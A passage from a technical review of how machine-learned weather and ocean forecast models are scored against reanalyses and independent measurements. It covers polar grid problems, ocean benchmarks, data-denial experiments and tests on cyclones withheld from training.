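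HRES had the lowest RMSE against the stations, by a small margin, but the highest against ERA5. The table also gives the RMSE expected against the stations if each model's differences from ERA5 were unrelated to ERA5's own errors there. This expected RMSE combines the model's RMSE against ERA5 with ERA5's RMSE against the stations, which was 2.71 metres per second (m/s).

| Model | RMSE against ERA5 | Expected RMSE at stations | Actual RMSE at stations | Bias at stations |
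|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.31 m/s | 3.01 m/s | 2.89 m/s | −1.21 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.14 m/s | 2.94 m/s | 2.94 m/s | −1.26 m/s |
| FourCastNet 3 | 1.24 m/s | 2.98 m/s | 2.96 m/s | −0.85 m/s |

The learned models score about as expected, so their departures from ERA5 mostly add error. HRES scores better than expected, so some of its departures from ERA5 bring it closer to the measurements. Those improvements count as errors when HRES is tested against ERA5.

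This calculation is rough because the published RMSEs are averages across stations and the ERA5 figure comes from about a third as many measurements. HRES also started from ECMWF's operational analysis, while the learned models started from ERA5, so HRES's advantage may come from its starting state.

A learned model can closely reproduce the bias in its training data. At the stations, winds are 0.89 m/s too weak in ERA5 and 0.85 m/s too weak in FourCastNet 3, which was trained on it. GraphCast and the physics-based HRES have larger biases, so these results don't suggest that physics-based models avoid the problem.

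### Terrain as a cause of wind errors

Much of the error in Norway probably comes from terrain. Near 70°N, a quarter-degree grid cell is about 28 km north to south and 10 km east to west. It can contain a fjord, a mountain ridge and open sea, but the model predicts a single wind for the whole cell. CARRA1, a regional reanalysis with a 2.5 km grid, has a bias of only −0.28 m/s and an RMSE of 2.41 m/s at the stations. The finer grid is a likely reason, though CARRA1 also uses a different forecast model.

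The errors also vary much more between stations than between models. At Fakken, on an exposed coastal ridge where mountains channel the wind, the RMSE was 4.6–5.2 m/s for all three models. At Bardufoss, in a sheltered valley, it was below 1.8 m/s. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models do well at Bardufoss by coincidence, because they represent the area as rough mountain terrain, which slows the forecast wind, and the valley is calm. The errors at Bardufoss are still among the largest in the study relative to average wind speed, which is low there.

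A model with one wind value per cell cannot match both the ridge and the valley, so more observations alone would not solve this problem. The same limit applies to Antarctic coastal stations, where the effects of terrain and sparse data are hard to separate because the two occur together.

When the stations recorded winds of at least 10.8 m/s, HRES forecasts were too weak by 5.5 m/s, GraphCast's by 5.4 and FourCastNet 3's by 5.0. Part of this error arises because selecting cases with strong measured winds also selects those in which the forecast happened to be too low. In near-calm conditions, the forecasts were 1.5–1.9 m/s too strong. FourCastNet 3 may do best in strong winds because Chen and colleagues used a single random forecast from it, which avoids the blurring caused by averaging.

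Forecast accuracy did not clearly decline after the models' training periods, which ended in 2016 for FourCastNet 3 and 2017 for GraphCast. In forecasts going back to 2010, the RMSE after the training period was 0.01 m/s higher for FourCastNet 3 and 0.05 m/s lower for GraphCast. Both differences are within sampling error.

The yearly comparison with HRES is slightly less reassuring, because both learned models fell further behind it. FourCastNet 3's RMSE was about 0.03 m/s higher than that of HRES in 2016 and 2017, and 0.09 m/s higher on average from 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's gap grew from 0.02 to 0.05 m/s. But ECMWF kept upgrading HRES over those years, so the gaps could have grown even if the learned models got no worse.

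### Polar grids and FourCastNet's breakdown

Some polar failures come from the model's grid rather than from sparse observations. Many learned models use a grid with 1,440 points at each of 721 latitudes. Neighbouring points are 28 km apart on the equator but only 120 m apart at the last latitude before the pole, and at the pole itself all 1,440 points are the same place.

In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the original FourCastNet first broke down at the poles, probably because it treats the globe as a flat rectangle. It processes this rectangle with Fourier transforms, which break a map into waves and assume that opposite edges join. That is correct for the east and west edges, but it also makes the North Pole a neighbour of the South Pole. Small errors at these edges can grow as the model uses each forecast as input for the next.

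Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the behaviour of FourCastNet-SFNO supports it. That version uses transforms designed for a sphere and did not blow up in the same 15-day tests. Better polar observations would not have stopped the original model from blowing up, a failure that is also much easier to notice than a warm bias.

The grid affects scoring too. About 22% of its points lie within 20° of a pole, but that region is only 6% of the Earth's surface. Weighting each point by the area it represents corrects the imbalance, but polar errors then barely affect a global average. Scoring regions separately can help, but Masi and Balestriero group by country, which does not isolate the sea ice.

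Some tests leave out large parts of the polar regions. An ECMWF forecasting competition scores the polar bands separately, but for near-surface temperature it counts only grid cells that are more than half land, which excludes the Arctic Ocean. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined winter temperature biases in learned models using only land points outside Antarctica and Greenland. Neither test measures temperature errors over winter sea ice.

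## Forecasts over and within the ocean

Satellites measure the temperature, height and waves of the sea surface almost everywhere outside the ice, but they cannot measure the water below. Learned models' forecasts of the quantities that satellites measure well mostly agree with independent instruments. Forecasts of currents and deeper temperatures are more like weather forecasts over sparsely observed land and ice, because the reanalysis contains large errors that the forecasts can share. Even so, some learned ocean models match or beat physics-based ones when compared with direct measurements.

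### Waves and winds

Masi and Balestriero found that learned weather models have similar errors over land and water, but they scored the models against ERA5. A more independent test is hard to arrange at sea because ERA5 assimilates pressure from drifting buoys, pressure and wind reports from ships and moored buoys, and winds that satellite radars infer from the roughness of the water. As with weather stations on land, a lasting bias in one of these instruments could affect both the forecast and the test.

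*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AIFS trained to predict waves as well. Several days ahead, its error in significant wave height (roughly the average height of the highest third of waves) was about 10% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based wave model, equivalent to a gain of about one day of lead time. The error was lower when measured against both buoys and satellite altimeters, which measure the sea surface by radar. The buoy comparison is more independent because the wave record used for training had assimilated altimeter data.

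Better training data probably helped Hahner and colleagues' model predict the highest waves. ERA5's wave heights agree well with buoys on average (bias −0.06 m, RMSE 0.33 m) but are too low in extreme seas, according to *New features of the sea-surface slope distribution revealed by IASI observations* (2026). Hahner and colleagues instead trained their model on a new wave record that includes a statistical correction to the winds driving the waves. The model still underestimates the strongest winds, but not the highest waves.

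The learned model did worse than the physics-based one near the edge of the sea ice. Waves die out over a short distance there, and training on squared error blurs the transition. A version that also predicts sea ice reduced this problem.

The evaluation compared forecasts of sea surface temperature and height with ORAS6, the ocean reanalysis that also supplied the training data. The learned models had lower temperature errors than the IFS and much smaller biases in the tropics and the northern hemisphere. Some of this advantage may arise because the models learned ORAS6's own biases.

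The models' sea-level forecasts were too low, and the error grew with lead time. Hahner and colleagues suspect that the models drift towards the average of their training years, 1993–2022, when the sea was lower. If so, climate change caused this failure, and comparison with the reanalysis could reveal it because satellite observations keep the reanalysis's sea level close to reality.

The wave results don't show how well learned models forecast wind over the Southern Ocean or the tropical Pacific. *Evaluation of Near-Taiwan Strait Sea Surface Wind Forecast* (2024) tests Pangu-Weather against buoys and nearby stations, but results from a narrow strait between mountainous coasts are a poor guide to forecast skill over the open ocean.

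Marine observations contain information that global forecasts miss. *Observation-driven correction of numerical weather prediction for marine winds* (2025) describes a learned correction to the US weather agency's physics-based forecasts, based on recent reports from ships, buoys, tide gauges and coastal stations. Over the Atlantic, the correction reduced wind errors at all lead times up to 48 hours.

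### GLORYS12 and the gaps beneath it

Most learned ocean models train on GLORYS12, a reanalysis from the EU's Copernicus Marine Service that starts in 1993. It has cells about 8 km wide and 50 levels down to 5,728 m, according to *OceanDepths* (2026), a dataset that pairs surface and subsurface measurements. GLORYS12 assimilates satellite measurements of sea level, surface temperature and sea ice, along with temperature and salinity profiles from instruments in the water. Most of the profiles come from Argo floats, about 3,000 drifting robots that typically sink to 2,000 m and take measurements as they rise.

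GLORYS12 does not assimilate measurements of currents. It calculates them from its physics-based ocean model, the winds, and the temperature, salinity and height of the water. For recent years, the winds come from ERA5, so ERA5's errors over the ocean can also affect GLORYS12.

Subsurface measurements were much sparser before the Argo programme began around 1999, and its floats took several years to spread. Hahner and colleagues explain that ORAS6 relied more on satellite altimetry to reconstruct the circulation in those early years. GLORYS12 uses similar observations, so roughly the first decade of its record is probably less reliable below the surface.

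Floats also leave a gap under sea ice, because they need to surface to transmit their data. Ordinary floats do not go below 2,000 m. Below that depth, GLO12, the physics-based forecasting system built on the same ocean model as GLORYS12, constrains its analysis with a long-term average. As with ERA5 in sparsely observed regions, users cannot tell this from the values alone.

### One forecast scored against three references

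El Aouni, Gaudel and colleagues, in *OceanBench*, created a benchmark that scores ocean forecasts against GLORYS12, GLO12's analysis and direct measurements. The measurements come from Class 4, a shared test run by the OceanPredict forecasting community. It includes:

- temperature and salinity from Argo floats
- surface temperature and currents from drifting buoys
- sea level from satellite altimeters

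Class 4 predates the learned models. *XiHe* (2024) used it to compare a learned model with four physics-based systems, and *GLONET* (2024) used it to evaluate another learned model. OceanBench standardizes these comparisons by starting every model from the same GLO12 state each week of 2024. Mercator Ocean International developed GLO12 and GLONET and led the work on OceanBench.

Holmberg, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in *Njord* to compare GLO12 with GLONET, XiHe, WenHai and their own learned model, Njord. The table shows the RMSE of the near-surface eastward current in metres per second. The measurements are from a depth of 15 m, while the other two references are for 0.5 m.

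| Reference | GLO12, day 1 | GLO12, day 10 | Njord, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLO12's own analysis | 0.027 | 0.120 | 0.136 |
| GLORYS12 | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Drifting buoys | 0.206 | 0.236 | Lower than GLO12 |

GLO12 scores better than Njord against GLO12's own analysis, while Njord scores better against the reanalysis that supplied most of its training data. The buoys are a fairer reference because neither the analysis nor the reanalysis assimilates their current measurements. Njord also scores better against the buoys, but its score is for the average of 20 forecasts, and averaging lowers RMSE by smoothing the currents.

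On day one, GLO12's error is nearly eight times larger against the buoys than against its own analysis. Some of this difference is representativeness error. But over the next nine days, the squared error grows by almost the same amount, 0.0137 m²/s² against the analysis and 0.0133 m²/s² against the buoys. Scoring against the analysis seems to capture how much the forecast deteriorates but miss most of the error already present on day one.

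### Temperature at different depths

Against Argo floats, the ten-day temperature forecasts had these RMSEs:

| Depth | GLO12 | GLONET | WenHai | XiHe | Njord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–100 m | 1.15°C | 1.35°C | 1.24°C | 1.08°C | 1.12°C |
| 100–300 m | 1.00°C | 1.05°C | 0.99°C | 0.89°C | 1.12°C |
| 300–600 m | 0.69°C | 0.65°C | 0.68°C | 0.60°C | 0.72°C |

XiHe is the most accurate in all three layers and also has lower salinity errors than GLO12 in the two deeper ones. Njord does best in the top five metres, with an error of 0.91°C compared with 0.96°C for GLO12. Holmberg and colleagues attribute Njord's weaker results at depth to its having only six depth levels.

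Without float measurements, GLO12 would appear more accurate than XiHe at depth. On day one, XiHe's temperature error at 500 m is 0.27°C against GLO12's analysis, compared with 0.08°C for GLO12's own forecast. Against floats between 300 and 600 m, XiHe's error is 0.53°C and GLO12's is 0.62°C. Both forecasts start from the same state, so XiHe must be bringing it closer to the measurements. It may be correcting errors in GLO12, or just smoothing out eddies that GLO12 misplaces.

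GLO12's error between 300 and 600 m rises only from 0.62°C on day one to 0.69°C on day ten, so about four fifths of the final squared error is already present on day one. The day-one error includes representativeness error as well as error in the starting state.

Comparisons between lead times are less reliable than comparisons between models on the same day. For example, GLO12's error between 100 and 300 m falls from 1.00°C on day one to 0.91°C on day five. Forecasts don't normally improve with lead time, so a change in the set of float measurements is a more likely cause.

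WenHai's salinity scores also look wrong. A week ahead at 500 m, its RMSE is 0.81 against GLORYS12 but 0.055 against GLO12's analysis, in practical salinity units (roughly grams of salt per kilogram of water). GLO12's forecast has an RMSE of 0.037 against that analysis and 0.087 against GLORYS12. If all these scores covered the same points, WenHai's RMSE against GLORYS12 could be at most the sum of the other three, about 0.18. A data-processing error or a mismatch in the points compared seems likely.

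El Aouni and colleagues ranked WenHai last among the learned models when scored against GLORYS12, and suggested that its built-in physical formulas may limit it. The salinity scores are weak evidence for that explanation.

### Errors by region

OceanBench gives only global scores. Jia, Han and colleagues (2025) provide some regional results in *OceanForecastBench*. They trained four general-purpose neural networks on GLORYS12 and compared them with PSY4, Mercator's physics-based system, using measurements from 2022 and 2023 at about 100 million locations.

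PSY4 had the lowest temperature errors at every depth tested, down to 644 m. The networks compared with it use cells about 150 km wide, too coarse to represent most eddies, so this does not contradict XiHe's good results. All the models had difficulty between about 100 and 200 m, where temperature changes sharply with depth.

At ten days, temperature errors exceeded 1.2°C along many coasts and in strong currents such as the Gulf Stream, but were below 0.6°C in the open tropical ocean. As with the country scores on land, raw error partly reflects how much the temperature varies in each place. But the error maps for all five models also closely resembled the map of errors in the starting data. Jia and colleagues conclude that the forecasts preserve these initial errors regardless of the type of model.

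The neural networks beat PSY4 on currents at longer lead times, but no model did well. The correlation between forecast and measured departures from the long-term average stayed below 0.5. Currents were especially hard to forecast in the Indian Ocean.

The reference data can become sparse too. Jia and colleagues had so few drifting-buoy measurements after October 2023 that the scores fluctuated wildly, and they used only 2022 for their overall assessment of surface temperature.

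### When the satellite data are also the training data

A test can lack independence even where satellite coverage is dense. In *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts*, Zu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three learned models in the north-western Pacific from January to April 2026. One of them, Skyocean, was trained on AVISO, a gridded map of sea level from several altimeters, and also uses it as input.

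Skyocean had the lowest sea-level error against AVISO at every spatial scale. When the models were compared with SWOT, a newer satellite that measures wide strips of ocean in finer detail, Skyocean kept its lead only for patterns more than 300 km across. WenHai was better between 70 and 300 km, and the two were about equal at smaller scales. Skyocean's error for unusually high and low sea levels was also substantially larger against SWOT. Part of that increase comes from SWOT's finer detail, so the change in ranking is stronger evidence that the AVISO comparison overstated Skyocean's accuracy.

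Zu and colleagues also checked whether each model's currents were consistent with its own sea level, a check that requires no reference data. Over large distances, the slope of the sea surface and the Earth's rotation largely determine the currents. On day one, Skyocean's currents differed from those calculated from its sea level by 0.18 m/s, compared with about 0.10 m/s for WenHai. Skyocean takes its sea level from AVISO and its currents from an ocean analysis, so its inputs may not have matched. Skyocean's difference shrank to 0.14 m/s by day seven.

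These physical checks could be used in places without instruments, but so far they reach only 644 m deep. The Argo scores in OceanBench stop at 600 m, while the ocean is about 3,700 m deep on average. Jia and colleagues give regional scores, but no separate ones for the Southern Ocean or the Arctic. So little of this evidence applies to the deep ocean or the water under the ice, where the training data are probably least reliable.

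## What happens when observations are removed or added

Regional scores cannot separate the effect of a bad starting analysis from the effects of poor training data or unpredictable weather. A data-denial experiment isolates the effect of missing observations on the starting analysis. Researchers run a forecasting system twice over the same dates, once with all the usual observations and once without some of them, and compare the forecasts. The weather, place and forecast model are the same in both runs, so any systematic difference comes from the missing observations.

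Weather centres regularly remove or add observations in experiments with physics-based systems, as *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) notes, but results for learned models are recent. Most experiments with learned models change only the state from which the forecast starts and leave the training data unchanged.

### Removing observations from AIFS and the IFS

In *A comparison of observing system experiments*, Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) produced five sets of analyses with ECMWF's assimilation system. One set used all the observations, and the others each left out one type: microwave satellite data, infrared satellite data, radio occultation, or "conventional" data (nearly all non-satellite observations). They started both AIFS and the IFS from each set, so any difference in how much accuracy the two lost came from the models. They scored the forecasts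 against ECMWF's operational analysis from the second day on, because errors shared by the forecasts and that analysis make earlier scores unreliable.

Both models got worse when conventional or microwave data were removed. Losing conventional data did the most harm in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, where most of those instruments are, and losing microwave data did the most harm in the southern hemisphere. In AIFS, each of these losses reduced lead time at day five by about six hours.

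AIFS usually lost more accuracy than the IFS when observations were removed. In the tropics, removing conventional, microwave or infrared data raised its five-day error for high-altitude winds by at least twice the percentage it did for the IFS. Conventional data also mattered more to AIFS in the tropics than any other type. Radio occultation was the exception, as removing it affected both models similarly below the stratosphere. This may be because AIFS has few stratospheric levels and its training gives them little weight.

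Bormann and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger losses. The first is that AIFS adds less error of its own during the forecast, so errors in the starting state make up more of the total. When all observations were used, AIFS forecast errors in the middle and upper troposphere were mostly 10–25% lower than those of the IFS.

This could account for much of the difference, but not for a doubling. Suppose the IFS has an RMSE of 1 and AIFS has 0.8, and missing observations add 0.04 to the mean squared error of both. The RMSE of the IFS rises by 2.0%, to 1.02, and that of AIFS by 3.1%, to 0.825. The same added error therefore causes a percentage increase about one and a half times as large in AIFS. AIFS also remains much more accurate than the IFS, as it did in the experiments.

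The second explanation is that the altered analyses are out-of-distribution for AIFS. Removing conventional data lowered average sea-level pressure by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes and cooled the lower tropical atmosphere by more than 0.4°C in places. Removing the other types mostly changed average temperatures in the troposphere by less than 0.2°C. AIFS forecasts similarly got worse after an upgrade of the IFS, even though the new analyses were more accurate, until ECMWF trained AIFS further on them.

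Bormann and colleagues think this second effect may well be the larger. But AIFS lost more in June to August 2022 than in December 2022 to February 2023, although the analyses shifted in both test periods. Its lead over the IFS was also about twice as large in the earlier period, which fits the first explanation. AIFS's training data run to 2022, though, so the model may have trained on the weather of that period, which could have inflated its scores with full observations. Training AIFS further on the reduced analyses would help separate the two effects, because it should recover only the loss caused by unfamiliar input.

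Nath and colleagues write that there is growing evidence that learned models lose skill at least as steeply as physics-based ones when observational coverage shrinks, but they cite no study for this. The ECMWF experiment, published a month earlier, is the closest test of the claim and supports it for three of the four types of observation. However, the experiment treats the tropics as a single band and does not cover African rainfall, the subject of Nath and colleagues' paper.

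### Adding simulated balloons over Africa

Researchers can also add simulated observations. In a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Sensitivity of precipitation forecasts in tropical Africa to available observations*, Froidevaux (2025) derived simulated balloon measurements from ERA5 and assimilated them into ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. The thesis compares six hypothetical networks, some global and some concentrated on Africa, in forecasts up to seven days ahead for September 2022.

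More profiles improved forecasts of pressure, temperature, moisture and wind, and cut RMSE by up to 30% at short lead times. The benefit faded much faster in tropical Africa than in Europe. After about four days, a network with balloons 480 km apart was hardly better than a medium-density one in Africa, whereas in Europe the difference lasted all seven days.

Rainfall forecasts improved less. Gains in tropical Africa were typically 1–3%, although they reached 30% for heavy rain. Gains in Europe were much larger. Dense observations within tropical Africa helped for the first one or two days. After that, accurate information from the whole tropical belt mattered more, because large weather systems from elsewhere had time to arrive.

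Froidevaux concludes that a spacing of about 700 km is enough to capture the large tropical waves that make African weather predictable several days ahead. Covering the study area at that spacing would take about 60 sites, some at sea, compared with nearly 130 at 480 km. When sites are closer together than 700 km, errors in how ICON represents storms limit the forecast more than missing observations do.

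Nath and colleagues suggested that sparse observations may explain why learned models improve so little on the IFS in the Congo Basin. The small improvements in rainfall forecasts in the thesis are weak evidence against this, but results from ICON may not apply to learned models. If AIFS is more sensitive to its starting state because it adds less error of its own, it could also benefit more from new balloon observations. Repeating the experiment with a learned model would test this.

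The simulated measurements also contain ERA5's errors, which are probably largest where the thesis adds the most information. ICON's short-range forecasts were too dry, and became drier as the network grew denser. Froidevaux suspects that pulling ICON towards ERA5 created a state that did not suit ICON's physics. A real balloon network would not have that problem, so the thesis may underestimate the gains in rainfall forecasts. But it covers only one month, and real balloons would be less evenly spaced and less reliable.

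### Inserting temperature into four learned models

Observations in sparse regions often cover only some variables. For example, satellites may constrain air temperature over an ocean while few instruments measure the wind. Temperature and wind are physically linked. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so a layer's temperature determines its thickness and hence the height of the pressure surfaces above it. Away from the equator, the slope of those surfaces largely determines the wind because the Earth rotates. A forecast model that has learned these links should improve its winds when it receives better temperatures.

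Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested this on FourCastNet-SFNO, Aurora, GraphCast and Prithvi WxC. They let each model run freely for 30 days, long enough for its forecast to lose all connection with the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced its temperatures every six hours with those from a reanalysis and compared the other variables with those in a run without replacements. They did the same with winds.

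The inserted data affected the other variables most in Prithvi WxC (52.2%), followed by Aurora (46.2%) and FourCastNet (42.6%), and least in GraphCast (20.5%). Inserting temperature at all 37 of GraphCast's levels made the model unstable, with self-reinforcing errors near the top of the atmosphere. Leaving out the 11 highest levels solved the problem.

The tropics are the harder test because the link between temperature and wind is weakest there. In 1969, Charney and colleagues found with a simple physics-based model that temperatures could be used to recover even equatorial winds, but only if the temperature errors were below about 0.25°C. In a later NASA model, the errors had to be unrealistically small. Inserting temperatures into Aurora and Prithvi WxC improved their tropical winds about 5.5 km up. Diggikar and colleagues take this as confirmation of the 1969 result.

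That is a best case, because the inserted temperatures were complete, had no simulated measurement error and were available everywhere every six hours. Each model was also tested with the reanalysis that supplied its training data, which was ERA5 for three of the models and NASA's MERRA-2 for Prithvi WxC. A model can therefore score well by reproducing the relationship between temperature and wind in its own reanalysis, even where that relationship is partly wrong. Prithvi WxC's first place is also less certain because its reanalysis and grid differed from those of the other models.

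GraphCast's weak response does not prove that it has learned less physics. Its standard software runs for at most ten days, and the researchers had to rebuild the set-up to reach 60. Replacing only the temperature also makes temperature and wind inconsistent in a way unlike anything in ERA5. The test therefore measures both whether a model has learned the physical links and whether it can handle an input that breaks them.

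### Learned systems that assimilate observations

AIFS and GraphCast need an analysis from a physics-based system. *FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that uses neural networks for both the forecast and the assimilation. Every six hours, it combines its own first guess with radio occultation data and data from five microwave instruments on three satellites. It uses no observations from stations, balloons or aircraft.

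Sun and colleagues removed one data source at a time over a year of tests. In one of two setups, each first guess still came from the full system, so the removed source was missing only from the latest data. The error in the height of pressure surfaces rose by 20% at several levels, especially without radio occultation or either of two microwave instruments. Removing one of the other microwave instruments made almost no difference.

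In the second experiment, the first guess also came from a system without the missing source, so errors could build up from one analysis to the next. This setup is closer to a region that never has the instrument. Losing radio occultation harmed nearly every variable, whereas in the first experiment it had mainly affected pressure heights at upper levels. The errors did not grow out of control during the year, so the system tolerated the loss of any single source. But these results are global averages against ERA5, and they may understate the harm where the remaining data are also poor.

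FuXi Weather appeared to do particularly well in central Africa. Its forecasts of low-level wind, surface temperature and pressure kept a correlation above 0.6 with the reference for all ten days, compared with about two days for HRES. Sun and colleagues attribute this to efficient use of satellite data.

The comparison is weak evidence that FuXi Weather was closer to the real weather than HRES, because Sun and colleagues scored FuXi Weather against ERA5, its training target, and HRES against its own analyses. Scoring both against station measurements would be a better test. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that FuXi Weather inherits ERA5's weaknesses through training.

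Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026, *FuXiWeather2*) tried to correct those weaknesses by adding measurements to the training target. The new system is trained to match ERA5 everywhere, and to match measurements from stations, balloons, ships and buoys wherever they report. It also takes in many more observations, including those same measurements.

The most independent check used radio occultation data from YunYao, a commercial Chinese satellite network. None of the compared systems had assimilated these data. Below about 9 km, FuXiWeather2's analyses were closer to them than ERA5 or the HRES analyses were. A learned system can therefore improve on the reanalysis it trained on, at least on average.

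The improvement may be smaller in data-sparse regions. Where there are no observations, the training target is ERA5 alone. Some of the satellite training data were also simulated from ERA5 because the real instruments were too new. The YunYao radio occultation data could help test whether the improvement is smaller in these regions, since they cover the globe fairly evenly, but the published scores are global averages. They also provide little information about temperature two metres above the ground, where the evidence for errors in ERA5 is strongest.

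### Models trained on observations alone

ECMWF's GraphDOP uses no reanalysis. It takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts what instruments will record over the next 12 hours, then uses its predictions as input to forecast further ahead. Training compares each prediction with the measurement, so a warm bias in ERA5 cannot enter through the training target. Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from nature*, present evidence that the model still develops an internal representation of the atmosphere's structure and motion.

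GraphDOP has no measurements to learn from in places without instruments, but it can still forecast there by applying relationships it learned elsewhere. For example, it may learn from stations in Europe how a satellite signal relates to the temperature near the ground, and use the same relationship in Chad. This works only if the relationship holds in both places. It may not hold over sea ice, where the surface emits radiation differently and thermometers are rare.

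Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, in *AI-DOP*, an ECMWF newsletter article from the winter of 2025–26, scored GraphDOP and the IFS against observations for June 2022, with both at the same resolution:

| Region and variable | Result |
|---|---|
| Northern mid and high latitudes, temperature at 2 m | GraphDOP starts with an RMSE of 1.8°C against 2.4°C for the IFS, and they converge at day 4 |
| Northern mid and high latitudes, wind at 10 m | GraphDOP has the lower error out to day 10 |
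| Northern mid and high latitudes, upper air | Similar for 24–36 hours, then the IFS is better |
| Tropics, upper air | GraphDOP does especially well for low-level temperature and mid-level pressure height in the first five days |

The tropical result is encouraging, but it averages over places with instruments, and there are no separate scores for Africa, the oceans or the poles. The surface scores cover only the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Part of GraphDOP's advantage in those surface scores may also come from learning how station sites differ from their surroundings, which the IFS cannot represent with one value per grid cell. That would help people near a station but not those in a region without any.

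Errors were higher in winter. Boucher and colleagues attribute this partly to less predictable weather and partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions, such as snow. A presentation from ECMWF (2025) includes a forecast of a rapid Arctic freeze in October 2022, but the forecast shows the microwave signal a satellite would record, not the air temperature above the ice.

Earlier attempts to forecast from raw observations had mixed results. Aardvark Weather, for instance, was less accurate than HRES, according to Sun and colleagues. Part of the difficulty is the lack of a first guess, which carries information from earlier observations and from better-observed regions upwind. Xu and colleagues say that systems without one perform poorly where observations are sparse. When Sun and colleagues trained a version of FuXi Weather's assimilation without a first guess, its forecasts of mid-level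 pressure height stayed useful for 8.25 days instead of 9.5, and its analysis errors peaked more sharply when satellite data were missing.

GraphDOP's approach has shown a similar weakness. Bormann and colleagues report that when ECMWF withheld observations from a very early version, its error rose up to a hundred times as much as the IFS's did. If the IFS's error rose by 1%, for example, an increase a hundred times larger would double the early model's error. They suggest training with some instruments deliberately left out, or training further on the reduced set of observations, but neither remedy had yet been confirmed.

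Field campaigns could supply some of the missing training data. These are short, intensive efforts to measure the atmosphere where the regular observing network is sparse, such as over polar ice. ECMWF slides describe a plan to add these measurements to the training set, but leave open whether a neural network can learn globally valid relationships from them. One way to find out would be to train on data from one Arctic expedition and test on data from another, as Hossain and colleagues did when they corrected ERA5's temperatures.

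## Storms withheld from training and record-breaking weather

Researchers can also remove the strongest storms from the training data, retrain the model, and test it on storms of that strength. This shows how well a model predicts events that are missing from its training data because they are rare, not because nobody measured them.

### FourCastNet without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They made five versions of the ERA5 training data for 1979–2015:

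| Training data | Global weather states removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All those with sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the total |
| Random removal | The same number, chosen at random from states without a strong cyclone |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

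Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure. In ERA5, 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the five-category hurricane scale, and the paper treats storms below 970 hPa as Category 5. The researchers trained FourCastNet from scratch five times on each of the five datasets, then tested the resulting 25 models on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023, using 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

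Trained on the full data, FourCastNet forecast the fall in pressure fairly well, although its storms were somewhat too weak. Removing training data at random made little difference, so having less of it was not a problem in itself.

The model trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted storm deepened for about a day and then stopped strengthening, with its pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. When they began a day after that point, the starting state already contained a storm stronger than any in the training data, and the model weakened it. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable and were about to blow up.

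For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from these models kept the storm's central pressure above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 and would have seen no sign of the error.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the failure. The models trained without strong cyclones had about the same errors as the other models for global weather, tropical weather, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones. A model's average error over all weather can hide its failure on a whole class of events, just as a global average can hide its failure in one region.

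The models trained without strong cyclones from a single ocean basin did much better in that basin. They forecast strengthening for every storm tested there, and pressures well below 970 hPa for many. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the model trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the one trained on the full data. It did worse on the others, perhaps because its training data contained far fewer strong cyclones overall.

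### Extrapolation and transfer

In these results, FourCastNet could not extrapolate, meaning it could not forecast an event stronger than any similar event in its training data. It could transfer to some extent, forecasting an event unprecedented in one place by using what it had learned from similar events elsewhere. Sun and colleagues call this "translocation".

What a model learns seems to transfer only between storms that work in the same way. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

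In a tropical cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the inward pressure force nearly balances the effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, about equally whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. The missing examples therefore seem to matter more than the broken balance. Enforcing the balance, as in common proposals to build physical laws into learned models, might not have helped.

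The experiment covers one type of event and one early model. Sun and colleagues expect the limit to apply to newer models because those models learn in much the same way, but the researchers did not retrain any of them.

### Dubai's rain in April 2024

A real storm tested transfer in newer models. On 16 April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, according to ERA5's average over a 100 km square. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead.

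FuXi forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead. The one-day forecast exceeded the local record, so blurring at longer lead times probably explains the low five-day forecast better than the rarity of the event.

The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but many storms of the same type elsewhere between 20°N and 50°N had brought as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, Sun and colleagues capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in the data for all similar storms outside the Dubai area, left Dubai's own data unchanged, and trained the existing model further on the altered data. The new model still forecast the right pressure and wind pattern, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm.

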